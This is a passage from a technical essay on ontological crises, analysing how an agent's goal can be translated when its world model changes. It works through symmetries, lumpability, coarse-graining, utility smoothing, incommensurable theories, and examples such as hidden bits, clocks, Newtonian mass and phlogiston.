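The argument from the agent's present state assumes that the agent cannot distinguish the symmetric states by observation. That assumption may fail if the agent learns its goal from a person who sees less than it does. Lang and Forré (2025) analyse this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They suppose that a person values a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) by a weighted sum of the strengths of its features. They call the function λ that gives these strengths the person's ontology. The person's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the features the person believes are present.

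A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ that converts another model's feature strengths, λ̂, into the person's, λ, so that Ψ∘λ̂ = λ. Like φ, it translates back into the terms in which the person's values are defined. If Ψ also correctly converts the other model's account of the person's beliefs, then that model can express every combination of values and feedback that the person's own features can. Ψ has to exist for this, but nobody needs to find it or show that it is unique, because the feedback is supposed to determine the values.

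It may not determine them completely. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity is

Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱),

where 𝒱 is the set of weights considered possible, ker(ℰ) contains the weights that make no difference to any feedback, and Λ converts weights into values of trajectories. In one example, a child called Alice rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. If she rates three stories and none is scary, her ratings reveal nothing about how much she likes scariness. Rating a scary story would settle it. So would knowing that her weight for scariness is exactly the negative of her weight for moral lessons.

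In another example, a robot hand moves around a 2 × 2 grid with a button in one cell, and can press in any cell. The person giving feedback watches from below, so they see each press but cannot tell the upper row from the lower. The true reward, R, is 1 for each press with the hand over the button. A second reward, R′, is 1 for pressing in a certain state where the hand is next to the button, and −1 for pressing in the same state with the rows swapped. Every trajectory looks the same from below when the rows are swapped, so the contributions of R′ cancel in all the feedback, and the feedback fits R and R + R′ equally well.

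Lang and Forré remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is the same under all eight rotations and reflections of the grid. The sixteen arrangements of hand and button then reduce to three: the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. If only presses can earn a reward, feedback on three observations determines the three unknown numbers.

The assumption is sensible for someone who doesn't care which way up the scene is, but the feedback cannot show whether it is true. If the person's true reward were R + R′, the method would still return R, with no sign of an error. An agent with a full view of the grid could then act on the wrong reward.

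### Irregular models and near-symmetries

Even large, realistic world models can have exact symmetries, because they often contain many objects of the same kind. In this they differ from random graphs, which almost never have an automorphism other than the identity when they are large. A single irregularity can still remove symmetries, as the lamp removed every rotation of the ring. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) points out that swapping entities can leave a model's learned mechanisms unchanged, and counts the resulting models as equivalent. If *k* objects are interchangeable and the rest of the model is irregular, there are *k*! automorphisms, and a goal about one particular object has *k*!/(*k* − 1)! = *k* translations. Checking for symmetries is not easy either. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) cites a proof that finding them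 in a discrete decision process is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic.

A model can also be nearly symmetric. Suppose each room in the ring has a light that is green half the time, except that in room 3 it is green 51% of the time. Only one map is now exactly right, with a score of zero, but a wrong rotation scores just 0.0008. In de Blanc's corridor, the poor prediction for stepping right from new location 3 adds about 1.02 by itself, more than a thousand times as much. A small error elsewhere in the new model could easily make a wrong rotation score best. The agent would need about 2,500 observations in a room to reduce the sampling error in its estimate of how often the light is green to one percentage point.

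Zhang and colleagues find a similar effect in learned representations. Their bound on the error in recovering the true factors is proportional to the shortfall in training divided by a "spectral gap". This gap measures how much more predictable the true factors are than nonlinear distortions of them. If the gap halves, the same shortfall allows twice the error. The factors are still unique up to rotation in theory, but imperfect training may not recover them.

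Near-symmetries can do more harm than exact ones. An agent that doesn't know where it is cannot favour one rival goal over another when the symmetry is exact, but with a near-symmetry it can eventually learn from the lights which room is which, and then go to the wrong one. Reliably remembering where it was when it changed models would prevent this, because that memory is much stronger evidence than a one-percentage-point difference in a light.

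## Many ways to map a fine model onto a coarse one

Several maps can fit equally well even when neither model has a symmetry. A new model often describes the world in finer detail than the old one. Pärnpuu calls this a change of granularity and gives the example of water, which one model describes as molecules and a finer one as hydrogen and oxygen atoms. A translation map then has to send many new states to each old state. This sorts the new states into blocks, and more than one way of sorting them may be acceptable.

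### When merged states form a proper model

A coarse model has to predict its own next state without the details it leaves out. *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes* (Tian and Kannan, 2006) explains the exact condition for this, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found for Markov chains. A Markov chain is a model whose next state depends only on the present one. If its states are divided into blocks, the chain is *lumpable* when the sequence of blocks is itself a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities wherever the original chain starts. This holds exactly when, for any two blocks E and F, every state in E has the same total probability of moving into F. Those shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the coarse model.

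An agent's world model also has actions and observations, so the condition must hold separately for each action, and all the states in a block must give the same probabilities for what the agent observes. For a map that sends each new state to a single old one, the equations φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ and A₁ = A₀φ hold exactly when both requirements are met and the shared probabilities match those of the old model.

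The forum post *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* gives an example of a bad merging. Someone draws balls from an urn and tracks only the number of blue balls drawn times the number of red ones. Suppose the product is 4. If they have drawn two balls of each colour, the next product is 6, but if they have drawn four blue balls and one red, it is 5 or 8. The total number of balls drawn does form a proper model, because it always goes up by one.

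The room with the status light fails the test too. If Cold consisted of states 1 and 2, heating would lead to Warm half the time from state 2 but never from state 1. The other two ways of dividing the three states into two blocks also fail, so only a probabilistic map can preserve the room's predictions.

A coarse model can even fit every observation without being a proper merging. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which states 1 and 3 lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let block A contain states 1 and 2, and block B states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks looks exactly like the tosses of a fair coin. But anyone who knows the exact state can predict the next block with certainty. An agent that modelled this world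 as a coin would have made no mistakes, even though the two states in each block lead to different blocks.

Rosas and colleagues call lumpability "the exception and not the rule". Even in a chain with only three states, merging two of them works only if both have the same probability of moving to the third. Lumpability is more common in systems with many interchangeable parts. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers, each step selects one of *n* molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*, regardless of which molecules are in the chamber. Counting the molecules in the left chamber therefore gives a proper model, which for 40 molecules has 41 states instead of about a trillion.

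Merging everything into a single state always passes, since every state moves into the only block with probability 1. Observations can rule this out, because states that look different cannot share a block. One can find the coarsest merging that respects observations by putting states that look the same into one block, then repeatedly splitting any block whose members have different probabilities of moving into some block, until no block needs splitting. But this preserves only the distinctions between states that affect what the agent will observe. If the goal concerns the welfare of strangers who affect nothing the agent sees, the coarsest merging puts states that differ only in whether those strangers are happy or miserable in the same block.

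### Two hidden bits

Suppose the old model has one hidden bit, which flips at each step with probability *p*, and the goal is to keep it at 1. The new model has two hidden bits, which flip independently, each with probability *p*. The agent's observations do not depend on any of these bits. The table shows the ways of dividing the four new states into two equal blocks, for *p* = 0.1.

| Map | New states that count as "bit at 1" | Chance of changing block |
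|---|---|---|
| First bit | 10, 11 | 0.1 |
| Opposite of the first bit | 00, 01 | 0.1 |
| Second bit | 01, 11 | 0.1 |
| Opposite of the second bit | 00, 10 | 0.1 |
| Parity (whether the bits differ) | 01, 10 | 0.18 |

The first four maps preserve predictions exactly, so "keep the bit at 1" has four meanings, two of them opposite to the other two. Parity also forms a proper two-state model, but it changes whenever exactly one bit flips, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This differs from *p* unless *p* is 0 or ½. Grouping the states into blocks of one and three fails Kemeny and Snell's condition, again unless *p* is 0 or ½.

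Matching predictions can rule out some maps. If the old bit had flipped 18% of the time, only parity and its opposite would have fitted. But the number of candidates grows quickly with the size of the new model. With *n* independent bits, the parity of any non-empty subset forms a proper two-state model, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 such models, or 1,023 for ten bits.

The two equations also allow mixtures, because any weighted average of exact maps is exact. An equal mixture of all four maps gives every new state a utility of ½, so the goal is lost. An equal mixture of "first bit" and "second bit" gives 0, ½ or 1, depending on how many bits are 1. This is a reasonable compromise, but the equations give no reason to prefer it.

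Symmetry explains some of this ambiguity, but ambiguity can remain without it. Suppose that in both models a bit goes from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.2. Taking the opposite of a bit then no longer preserves predictions. Suppose the new model also has a third bit, which at each step copies the second bit's previous value. Now the only relabelling of either model's states that preserves its dynamics is the one that changes nothing. But the maps "first bit" and "second bit" both still preserve predictions exactly.

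Knowing the present state narrows the choice of map, as it does with symmetries. In the original example, an agent that believes the old bit is 1 and the new bits are 1 and 0 can rule out two maps, leaving "first bit" and "opposite of the second bit". These are different goals, but they have the same expected utility under every plan that uses only the old actions and observations. The same is true of any two exact maps that send each new state to a single old one and agree about the present, because each reproduces the old model's expected utilities.

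The ambiguity matters when the new model includes an action that the old one did not. Suppose the agent discovers that a magnet can hold the second bit at 0 without affecting the first. Under "opposite of the second bit" the magnet achieves the goal permanently, and under "first bit" it is useless. The old model made no predictions about magnets, so preserving its predictions does not determine which map is right. This seems likely to happen in practice, since finer models are valuable largely because people can use them to find new things to do.

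### Value inside a merged block

Even if there is only one way to sort the states into blocks, how to value the states within each block is still open. U∘φ gives all the states in a block the same utility, but the old goal did not specify how to value differences that the old model could not represent.

Thomas Colthurst raised this objection to de Blanc's proposal in 2013. He imagines a universe that is a line with positions 0 to 9, and an agent whose utility equals its position. The agent then discovers that there are a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and that φ(*x*) is *x*/10 rounded down. The translated utility is a staircase, so the agent gains nothing by walking from 30 to 39 and then a whole unit with one more step. Colthurst compares this to aliasing in signal processing, the distortion that comes from recording a signal too coarsely. He thinks the agent probably wants something smoother,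 like *x*/10.

Whether this φ is a proper merging depends on what the agent can do. If it can only move ten positions at a time, every position in a block leads to the same next block, so the map satisfies Kemeny and Snell's condition. The staircase does no harm in this case, because the agent always keeps the same place within its block. If the agent finds a finer action, such as a single step, the staircase matters and the map fails the condition, because a step to the right leaves the block from 39 but not from 30.

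Colthurst proposes a Bayesian form of smoothing. The designer assigns a prior probability to every possible utility function on the new states. The agent then adopts the most probable function whose average over each block equals the old utility of that block. The table compares four candidates.

| Candidate | At 30 | At 34 | At 39 | At 40 | Average over 30–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
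| *x*/10 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4 | 3.45 |
| *x*/10 − 0.45 | 2.55 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3 |
| Sawtooth | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.55 | 4.45 | 3 |

Colthurst's suggestion, *x*/10, misses his constraint by 0.45 in every block. This is harmless, because subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes it without changing any decision. A more serious problem is that the constraint gives only ten equations for a hundred unknown utilities, which leaves 90 of them free. The sawtooth also meets the constraint, although an agent that followed it would prefer the low end of every block.

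The constraint also depends on how finely the new model divides each block. If position 39 turned out to be two states, one with a lamp on and one with it off, it would count twice in the average. Weighting states by probability would avoid this, but the probabilities depend on what the agent does.

So the choice of utility function has to depend mostly on the prior. Colthurst calls the considerations behind the prior *meta-preferences*, meaning preferences about which utility function to have, and suggests smoothness, symmetry and simplicity.

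Smoothness means that states the agent can easily move between should have similar utilities. Different measures of smoothness give different translations. Minimising the squared differences in utility between neighbouring positions gives a curve that flattens near both ends of the line, whereas minimising the squared changes in slope gives the straight line *x*/10 − 0.45. Smoothness is a poor criterion for some goals. Suppose the agent wants to be inside a room that occupies old position 9, with a utility of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If utility rises gradually on the way to the door, some positions between 80 and 89 have positive utility, so others must have negative utility to keep the average at 0. The agent would then prefer some spot at the far end of the line to one of these negative-utility positions near the room. The staircase seems the better translation of this goal.

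Symmetry means that relabellings compatible with the agent's actions should leave the utility function unchanged. With the two hidden bits, the map "first bit" requires utility to average 1 over states 10 and 11 and 0 over states 00 and 01. If swapping the bits must make no difference, 01 and 10 get the same utility, *t*, which leaves −*t* for 00 and 2 − *t* for 11. Smoothness suggests equal steps as the number of 1s increases, so *t* = ½, and the utility is the number of 1s minus ½. This function also satisfies the constraint for the map "second bit", so the agent no longer has to choose between those two maps. But no such function can also treat 0 and 1 alike, since 00 and 11 would then need the same utility, so the agent must still choose between a map and its opposite.

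Simplicity means preferring functions that short, fast programs can compute, which is close to choosing by description length.

Colthurst does not think mathematics can supply all of this. Suppose a designer makes a robot risk-averse about a resource X, so that it prefers a certain amount of X to an even chance of twice as much. The robot later discovers a resource Y. Unless it learns how far X and Y can replace each other, only its meta-preferences can make it risk-averse about Y. Colthurst sees no predetermined right answer here, and concludes that the designer must supply good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function.

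De Blanc's maps can be probabilistic, so the translated utility need not jump. For instance, φ could map 34.5, the midpoint of 30 to 39, entirely to old position 3 and 44.5, the midpoint of 40 to 49, entirely to old position 4, and mix the two in between. New position 39 then maps to old position 3 with probability 0.55 and to old position 4 with probability 0.45, which gives it a utility of 3.45, the same as the straight line.

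This works in the middle of the line, but a mixture of old utilities can never lie outside their range. Positions 95 to 99 all get a utility of 9, so an agent that wants to reach the end has no reason to take the last four steps. The mixed map also doesn't preserve predictions exactly. Suppose that in the old model a step to the right succeeds one time in ten. After a step from new position 39, the old model gives old position 5 a probability of 0.045, while φ gives it zero probability at new position 40. The dynamics required the mixture in the room with the status light, but here the only reason for it is that someone wanted a smooth result, which is again a meta-preference.

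### Which coarse-grainings to prefer

Some researchers have looked for standards that a good coarse-graining should meet whatever the goal. Rosas and colleagues base theirs on how software works. A program that adds two numbers depends on the values of its variables but not on the individual electrons in the computer. They call a coarse description *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the full details would. They prove this is equivalent to *causal closure*, which means that the coarse level includes every distinction that matters for its future. For example, someone who wants to control the number of molecules in each chamber of the Ehrenfest model gains nothing by choosing which molecules go where. This guarantee about interventions holds only if the fine model leaves out nothing relevant. If the coarse description is itself a Markov chain, closure amounts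 to lumpability under mild conditions.

But closure does not select a single level. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed coarse-grainings form a lattice, ordered by fineness from the full model to the constant map, which merges everything. One of their examples is a random walk on a network with two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty, where links within communities are stronger than links between them. The walker's community forms a closed description, and so does the size of that community, which merges communities of equal size. A goal of staying in one particular community can be expressed in terms of communities but not in terms of their sizes.

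Closure also doesn't single out things that people would care about. In another example, each cell in a ring holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value is the parity of its own value and those of its two neighbours. A single cell does not form a closed description, because its future depends on its neighbours, but the parity of the whole ring does, because it never changes. It would be strange to conclude that a goal about one cell was really about the parity of the ring.

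Rosas and colleagues simplify the lattice by comparing what the coarse descriptions compute. They group histories that give the same predictions, and compare the smallest machines that can generate each process. A description that contains only random noise passes the closure test, but its machine has a single state, the same as for the constant map. Two variables that always determine each other count as copies of one process. This removes some false alternatives, since a goal about one copy can be restated exactly in terms of the other. Two independent bits don't count as copies, because knowing one tells you nothing about the other.

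The simplification can also remove a goal. Suppose states *a* and *b* both lead to *c* or *d* with equal probability, and *c* and *d* both lead to *a* or *b* with equal probability. The smallest machine alternates between two states, one for *a* and *b* and one for *c* and *d*. It captures everything predictable about the process, but it can't represent an agent's preference for *a* over *b* because it merges them into one state.

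Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* studies a similar problem for computer programs, including neural networks. It describes a computation as a set of memory states and a function *f* that performs one step. An abstraction is a map A to a smaller set of states, together with an abstract step *f*′. It is consistent if A(*f*(*m*)) = *f*′(A(*m*)) for every memory state *m*, which is the deterministic version of φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ. Jenner points out that the full computation and a single state always meet this condition, though neither is a useful abstraction. He adds that a good abstraction should also be as small as possible and help predict the aspects of the output that people care about. He admits that much of the difficulty lies in making these requirements precise.

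Taken literally, these criteria have a trivial solution. Suppose people care only about some feature of the final output, and the abstraction map A takes any memory state, runs the rest of the computation and returns that feature. The feature stays the same from one step to the next, so the abstract step does nothing. This abstraction is small, consistent and perfectly predictive, but only because the map runs the computation itself. A translation map could contain a world model in the same way, so a good criterion needs to limit the complexity of the map as well as the size of the coarse model. Rosas and colleagues leave the complexity of the map to future work.

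Exact consistency may also be an unrealistic requirement. One commenter on Jenner's agenda argued that abstractions are "almost as a rule leaky", and that a safety result that needs exact consistency would probably leave most of the work undone. Jenner agreed that almost every abstraction used in practice would be inexact, but was optimistic that most of the theory would carry over. Allowing inexact maps makes it harder to choose a translation, because more maps become acceptable and the agent has to decide which errors matter.

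The same commenter expected most problems to have several acceptable abstractions. Jenner hoped for a good general framework, but thought there would often be many reasonable abstractions and that the best one would depend on its use. Choosing by use makes sense for someone who wants to understand a neural network and knows what they want to find out. But an agent in an ontological crisis would be choosing a map to serve its old goal, and the meaning of that goal is in doubt. The agent can still require the map to keep apart any old states that differ in utility, which rules out merging everything. This requirement doesn't help it choose among the four exact maps of the two hidden bits, because all four keep 0 and 1 apart.

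## When no good map exists

In the example with two hidden bits, the agent had too many good maps, but an agent can also have none. An old term may refer to nothing in the new model, as with "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. An old term may also correspond partly to several things in the new model, none of which does everything the old term did. Or the old model's dynamics may have no counterpart in the new one. An example with two small clocks proves that this last failure is possible.

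### Two clocks

Suppose the old model contains a hidden clock with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. The agent can advance the clock one position (from 2 it returns to 0) or hold it still, and nothing the agent observes depends on the position. The goal is to have the clock at 0, so U(0) = 1 and U(1) = U(2) = 0. In the new model the clock has only two positions, *a* and *b*, and advancing it switches between them.

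A translation map φ assigns to *a* and to *b* a probability distribution over the three old positions. Let R be the old model's "advance". Since advancing the new clock takes *a* to *b* and *b* to *a*, a map that preserves the dynamics must satisfy

φ(*b*) = Rφ(*a*) and φ(*a*) = Rφ(*b*).

Together these give φ(*a*) = R²φ(*a*), so advancing by two positions leaves φ(*a*) unchanged. Advancing by four therefore also leaves it unchanged, and on a three-position clock that is the same as advancing by one. So φ(*a*) and φ(*b*) each give every old position probability ⅓. No deterministic map works, because it would put all the probability on one position, and advancing would change that position.

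For any U, *a* and *b* therefore both receive the average of U(0), U(1) and U(2), so the translated utility is constant. For the U in this example, that average is ⅓. In the ring of four rooms, one map erased the goal but other exact maps kept it, whereas no exact map keeps it here.

For other clocks the loss can be partial. If the new clock has *n* positions, advancing the old clock by *n* must leave φ(*a*) unchanged, and how much is lost depends on the factors that the two numbers of positions share.

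| Old positions | New positions | Most informative exact translation of "clock at 0" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Utility 1 at every third new position, 0 elsewhere |
| 4 | 6 | Utility ½ at every second new position, 0 elsewhere |
| 3 | 2 | Utility ⅓ everywhere |

### The best map may be unusable

An agent that requires exact agreement gets the uniform map, but one that minimises de Blanc's score does not. The uniform map gives each of the new model's four transitions a probability of ½ and each of the old model's six ⅓, so its score is 4 log 2 + 6 log 3, or about 9.4. The map below scores about 5.3 when paired with a return map that sends 0 to *a* and both 1 and 2 to *b*.

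| New position | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *b* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that used this map would hold the clock at *a*. Exchanging *a* and *b* throughout leaves the score unchanged, and the agent would then hold the clock at *b*. Nothing about the clocks supports either preference. Both preferences arise because some map always has the lowest score, and an optimiser returns that map however bad it is.

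The agent needs a cut-off to reject such a map, but the criterion doesn't provide one. A fixed number won't work, because the score adds up errors over all states and actions. A model with a million states and an error of 0.00001 in each would score 10, worse than the clocks, although the map might be excellent. Averaging the errors would solve this, but a low average can hide complete failure in the few states that the goal is about. A sensible cut-off depends on which distinctions matter for the goal and how bad a mistake would be, and the dynamics and observations of the two models don't contain that information.

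A poor translation may be worse than none. Pärnpuu reproduces an informal typology in which the researcher Stuart Armstrong rates a very noisy utility function as more dangerous than a completely scrambled one, because people would find the change harder to detect. This judgement has no formal argument behind it, but the map in the table fits the description because it gives the agent a definite and plausible-looking goal.

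### Newton's mass

In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for all observers. In relativity, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass, *m*, is the same for all observers, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass, *m*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), gives the right momentum but depends on how fast the body moves relative to the observer.

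The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing in Newton's use of "mass" made it refer to rest mass rather than relativistic mass, or the reverse. He concluded that the word *partially denoted* both. A Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "Mass is the same for all observers" is true only of rest mass, and "momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, so both sentences are neither true nor false. Joining them with "and" produces a false sentence, because each reading makes one half of it false.

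One objection is that rest mass is the natural choice in relativity, since it is a property of the body alone, and most physicists now use the word "mass" only for this. That is a good reason to use the word this way today, but it doesn't show what someone wanted when they wrote a goal in Newton's terms. They may have cared about how hard a projectile would hit.

Suppose an agent wants a body with as much mass as possible, and it can have either a 1.5 kg ball at rest or a 1 kg ball moving at 0.8*c*. The first ball has more rest mass (1.5 kg to 1 kg), but the second has more relativistic mass (1.67 kg to 1.5 kg). The courier's three translations of velocity all ranked faster ships higher and differed only in how they ranked gambles, whereas these two translations of mass rank even guaranteed outcomes differently.

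Field's rule for sentences could be adapted to preferences, so that the agent prefers one option to another only if the first ranks higher under both readings. The agent would then prefer 2 kg to 1 kg at the same speed. This preserves nearly all of the goal at everyday speeds, but leaves the agent with no preference between the two balls.

Terms outside physics can also split into several meanings. On a common philosophical account, classical geneticists thought of a gene as the unit of function, of recombination (the exchange of material between paired chromosomes) and of mutation. Seymour Benzer's experiments then showed that units of function are typically far larger than units of recombination or mutation. An agent whose goal is to preserve as many genes as possible would have to decide which units to count. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, considers the philosophical account too simple, because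 most classical geneticists did not believe that a mutation changed the whole gene. If he is right, reading "gene" as the unit of mutation was never very plausible, but showing this takes historical evidence about how geneticists used the word.

People's loyalties can split too. In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. When Yugoslavia broke up, loyalty to Croatia and loyalty to Yugoslavia could require opposite actions.

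### Phlogiston and witches

Suppose the goal is to store as much phlogiston as possible. In the old theory, charcoal and metals are rich in phlogiston and lose it when they burn or rust. Modern chemistry contains no such substance, so a literal translation gives every state in the new model a utility of zero. This translation correctly reflects that phlogiston doesn't exist, but it preserves predictions badly, because in the old model a body without phlogiston cannot burn.

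A better map counts a body as rich in phlogiston if it can still combine with a lot of oxygen. Charcoal is then rich in it and rust has none, and heating rust with charcoal gives back the metal in both the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial structural continuity between these two theories, and also between the caloric and kinetic theories of heat. An agent that uses the phlogiston map will hoard charcoal and unrusted iron. That makes sense if the goal's author wanted fuel, but not if the author wanted to own the substance itself. Prediction matching selects the same map in either case.

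Pärnpuu calls goals "warrantless" when they rest on causal connections that do not exist. He imagines a medieval designer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to eradicate them. If the translation follows the causal role, the nearest counterparts of witches are bacteria and viruses. A translation that follows appearances would instead pick out the people whom the neighbours accused, and the machine would go on killing innocent people.

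Pärnpuu's machine measures its success by the level of disease, so it eventually finds that killing witches has no effect. It can correct itself because part of its goal, less disease, still means something in the new model. He also imagines a machine that is supposed to improve people's health but measures its success by how effectively it prays. Nothing corrects this machine, because its prayers still count as success whatever it learns about medicine. Pärnpuu finds it hard to see what could justify replacing "witches" with "bacteria" in a goal, and compares the problem to incommensurability.

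### Incommensurable theories

Pärnpuu separates changes of detail, which bridge laws can handle, from *incommensurable* changes, which he thinks neither bridge laws nor further observations can resolve. He puts the change from Newton to Einstein in the second group and concludes that the agent would need to understand the theories behind the concepts. Mass seems a poor example of this, because a physicist who fully understands both theories knows exactly how the two kinds of mass are related and still has to decide which one the goal was about.

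The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued more generally, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, that there is often no translation between two languages at all. He was replying to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had held that infinitely many translations can fit everything the speakers of two languages are disposed to say. Kuhn called two theories incommensurable if no common language can fully express both.

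His explanation is that people learn scientific terms in groups, together with the laws that use them. One student can learn "mass" by accepting Newton's second law, that force is mass times acceleration, and then discover the law of gravity by observation. Another can start from the law of gravity and discover the second law. They agree about every object as long as both laws hold. If the Moon's motion did not fit the theory, the first student could revise the law of gravity but not the second law, and the other could revise the second law but not the law of gravity.

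Two designers with these educations could write the same goal about mass and mean different things by it. The difference would not affect anything in the old model, so comparing the two models could not reveal it.

Incommensurable theories can still compete on evidence. Kuhn repeatedly denied that incommensurable meant incomparable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains. Paul Feyerabend, who introduced the term along with Kuhn in 1962, described how experiments on Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid) could favour the kinetic theory over its rival even though neither theory's predictions could formally contradict the other's. If Feyerabend was right, evidence can give an agent good reason to adopt a new model without also supplying a map between the old model and the new one.

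But Kuhn's standard for translation is much stricter than an agent needs. He required a manual that replaces each statement with another and always preserves its truth. A translated utility function only has to assign a value to each state in the new model, and the bridge law for temperature can supply those values even if the rest of thermodynamics cannot be translated.

Kuhn also thought that people can learn a language they cannot translate. A historian can become bilingual this way. Similarly, an agent could keep its old model and use it to work out what the goal once meant. But to evaluate a new state, the agent would still have to determine which old state corresponds to it.

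Kitcher argues that a later scientist can say what an earlier one was talking about even though the terms of their theories do not match. A term's *reference potential* is the set of events that can fix what it refers to, and different events can fix it for different uses of the term. Joseph Priestley, for example, called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". The name referred to oxygen when he used it for the gas he had collected, but to nothing when he used it for whatever remains after one removes the phlogiston from air. A chemist today can describe both cases in modern terms.

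Kitcher decides between them by looking for the intention that best explains why the speaker said what they did. One scientist may offer a description in the hope that it picks out a natural kind, and abandon it if it doesn't. Another may mean whatever fits the description, even if it isn't a natural kind. A historian can look for evidence of these intentions in letters and laboratory notes. Interpreting a goal of filling a room with dephlogisticated air takes the same kind of evidence, which a utility function written as a bare formula doesn't include. Kitcher's reply therefore works for goals only if the agent knows something about how the people who wrote them used the words.

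### The diamond maximizer

Some agents cannot adopt the new model. Arbital describes a version of its diamond-making agent that has unlimited computing power but considers only universes made of classical atoms. The agent represents each atom by a number for its type and a list of the atoms bonded to it, so it can count diamond directly.

If this agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics, it cannot conclude that atoms have nuclei. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a giant computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and controlling what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do in practice.

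Arbital points out that an agent that can believe in quarks would behave the same way if it gave every universe made of quarks the same utility. Suppose it gives classical atoms a probability of one in a billion. The quark universes add the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so the agent's choices depend only on what would happen if classical atoms were real.

The same could happen with the clocks. If the agent gives the two-position clock a constant utility but still gives the three-position clock a small probability, it will act as though there were three positions. An agent may therefore still act even when the translation has erased its goal.

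The commenter who blamed hand-built models for this problem wrote six months later that it still looked like an artefact of the diamond example, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same view independently. The objection is fair for nuclear physics, where a good map exists and the agent fails only because its design gives it no way to use the map. But a more flexible design would not produce a good map between the two clocks. According to Arbital, the problem is also likely to arise well before an agent discovers new physics, when the agent finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows.

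### Measuring the mismatch

A measure of how badly two models match might help to set a cut-off. In *Generalised models*, Stuart Armstrong describes a model by a set of features and a probability distribution over possible worlds, each of which assigns values to the features. A relation *r* pairs worlds of one model with compatible worlds of the other. Its length, L(*r*), is the smallest total change to the two distributions that would make them agree exactly along *r*.

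Suppose the old model gives Cold and Warm a probability of ½ each, and the new model gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If *r* pairs states 1 and 2 with Cold and state 3 with Warm, Cold has a total probability of 0.6 in the new model. Moving 0.1 from Cold to Warm changes each probability by 0.1, so L(*r*) = 0.2. The opposite pairing, with states 1 and 2 as Warm, also has length 0.2, so the measure does not distinguish the goal from its reverse here.

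Armstrong proves that lengths satisfy a triangle inequality if every world with positive probability has a counterpart with positive probability in the other model. The mismatch after several changes of model is then at most the sum of the mismatches from each change. This condition fails in many cases where an old term refers to nothing. For example, the result does not apply if the old model gave positive probability to worlds with witches and the new model has no counterpart for those worlds.

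Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, proposes L(*r*) as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. It combines differences in the models' predictions with differences in how likely they consider unusual situations. It does not account for how different the models' concepts are, and he tentatively suggests a separate measure for this, based on mutual information. He notes that L(*r*) may be low only because the models disagree in situations that are unlikely.

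This last point is a serious limitation for an agent with a goal. Suppose the two models disagree only about speeds close to that of light, and each gives such speeds a total probability of 0.001. L(*r*) is then at most 0.002. But an agent that wants mass or velocity may build machines that reach these speeds, so situations that were rare when it measured the mismatch become common.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022) argues that none of Armstrong's conditions on *r* captures the relationship that matters. A yes-or-no relation fits badly with models whose features are related by probabilities, and its meaning is unclear if the models disagree about the world. The post suggests replacing the relation with a joint distribution over both models' features, from which each model could be recovered. This would resemble a probabilistic translation map, but it would not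 settle which map to use, since the same two models can be recovered from many joint distributions.

### Near-enough successors

The best reply to these cases is that they are rare, because a new theory usually contains something close enough to what the old one described. David Lewis made this idea precise in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. If we define an old term as whatever plays a certain role in the old theory, and the new theory implies that something plays that role, then the bridge law follows from the new theory and we don't have to add it. Lewis allowed the new thing to play the role imperfectly, as long as it came close enough. The continuity between phlogiston and oxygen suggests that even badly mistaken theories can have successors of this kind.

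The new model must also reproduce the old model's successful predictions, which is another reason to expect such successors, but only for the parts of the old model that contributed to those predictions. The hidden clock never affected an observation, so the new model did not need to keep a third position. A goal of saving souls has a similar problem if the old model's beliefs about souls never helped it predict anything.

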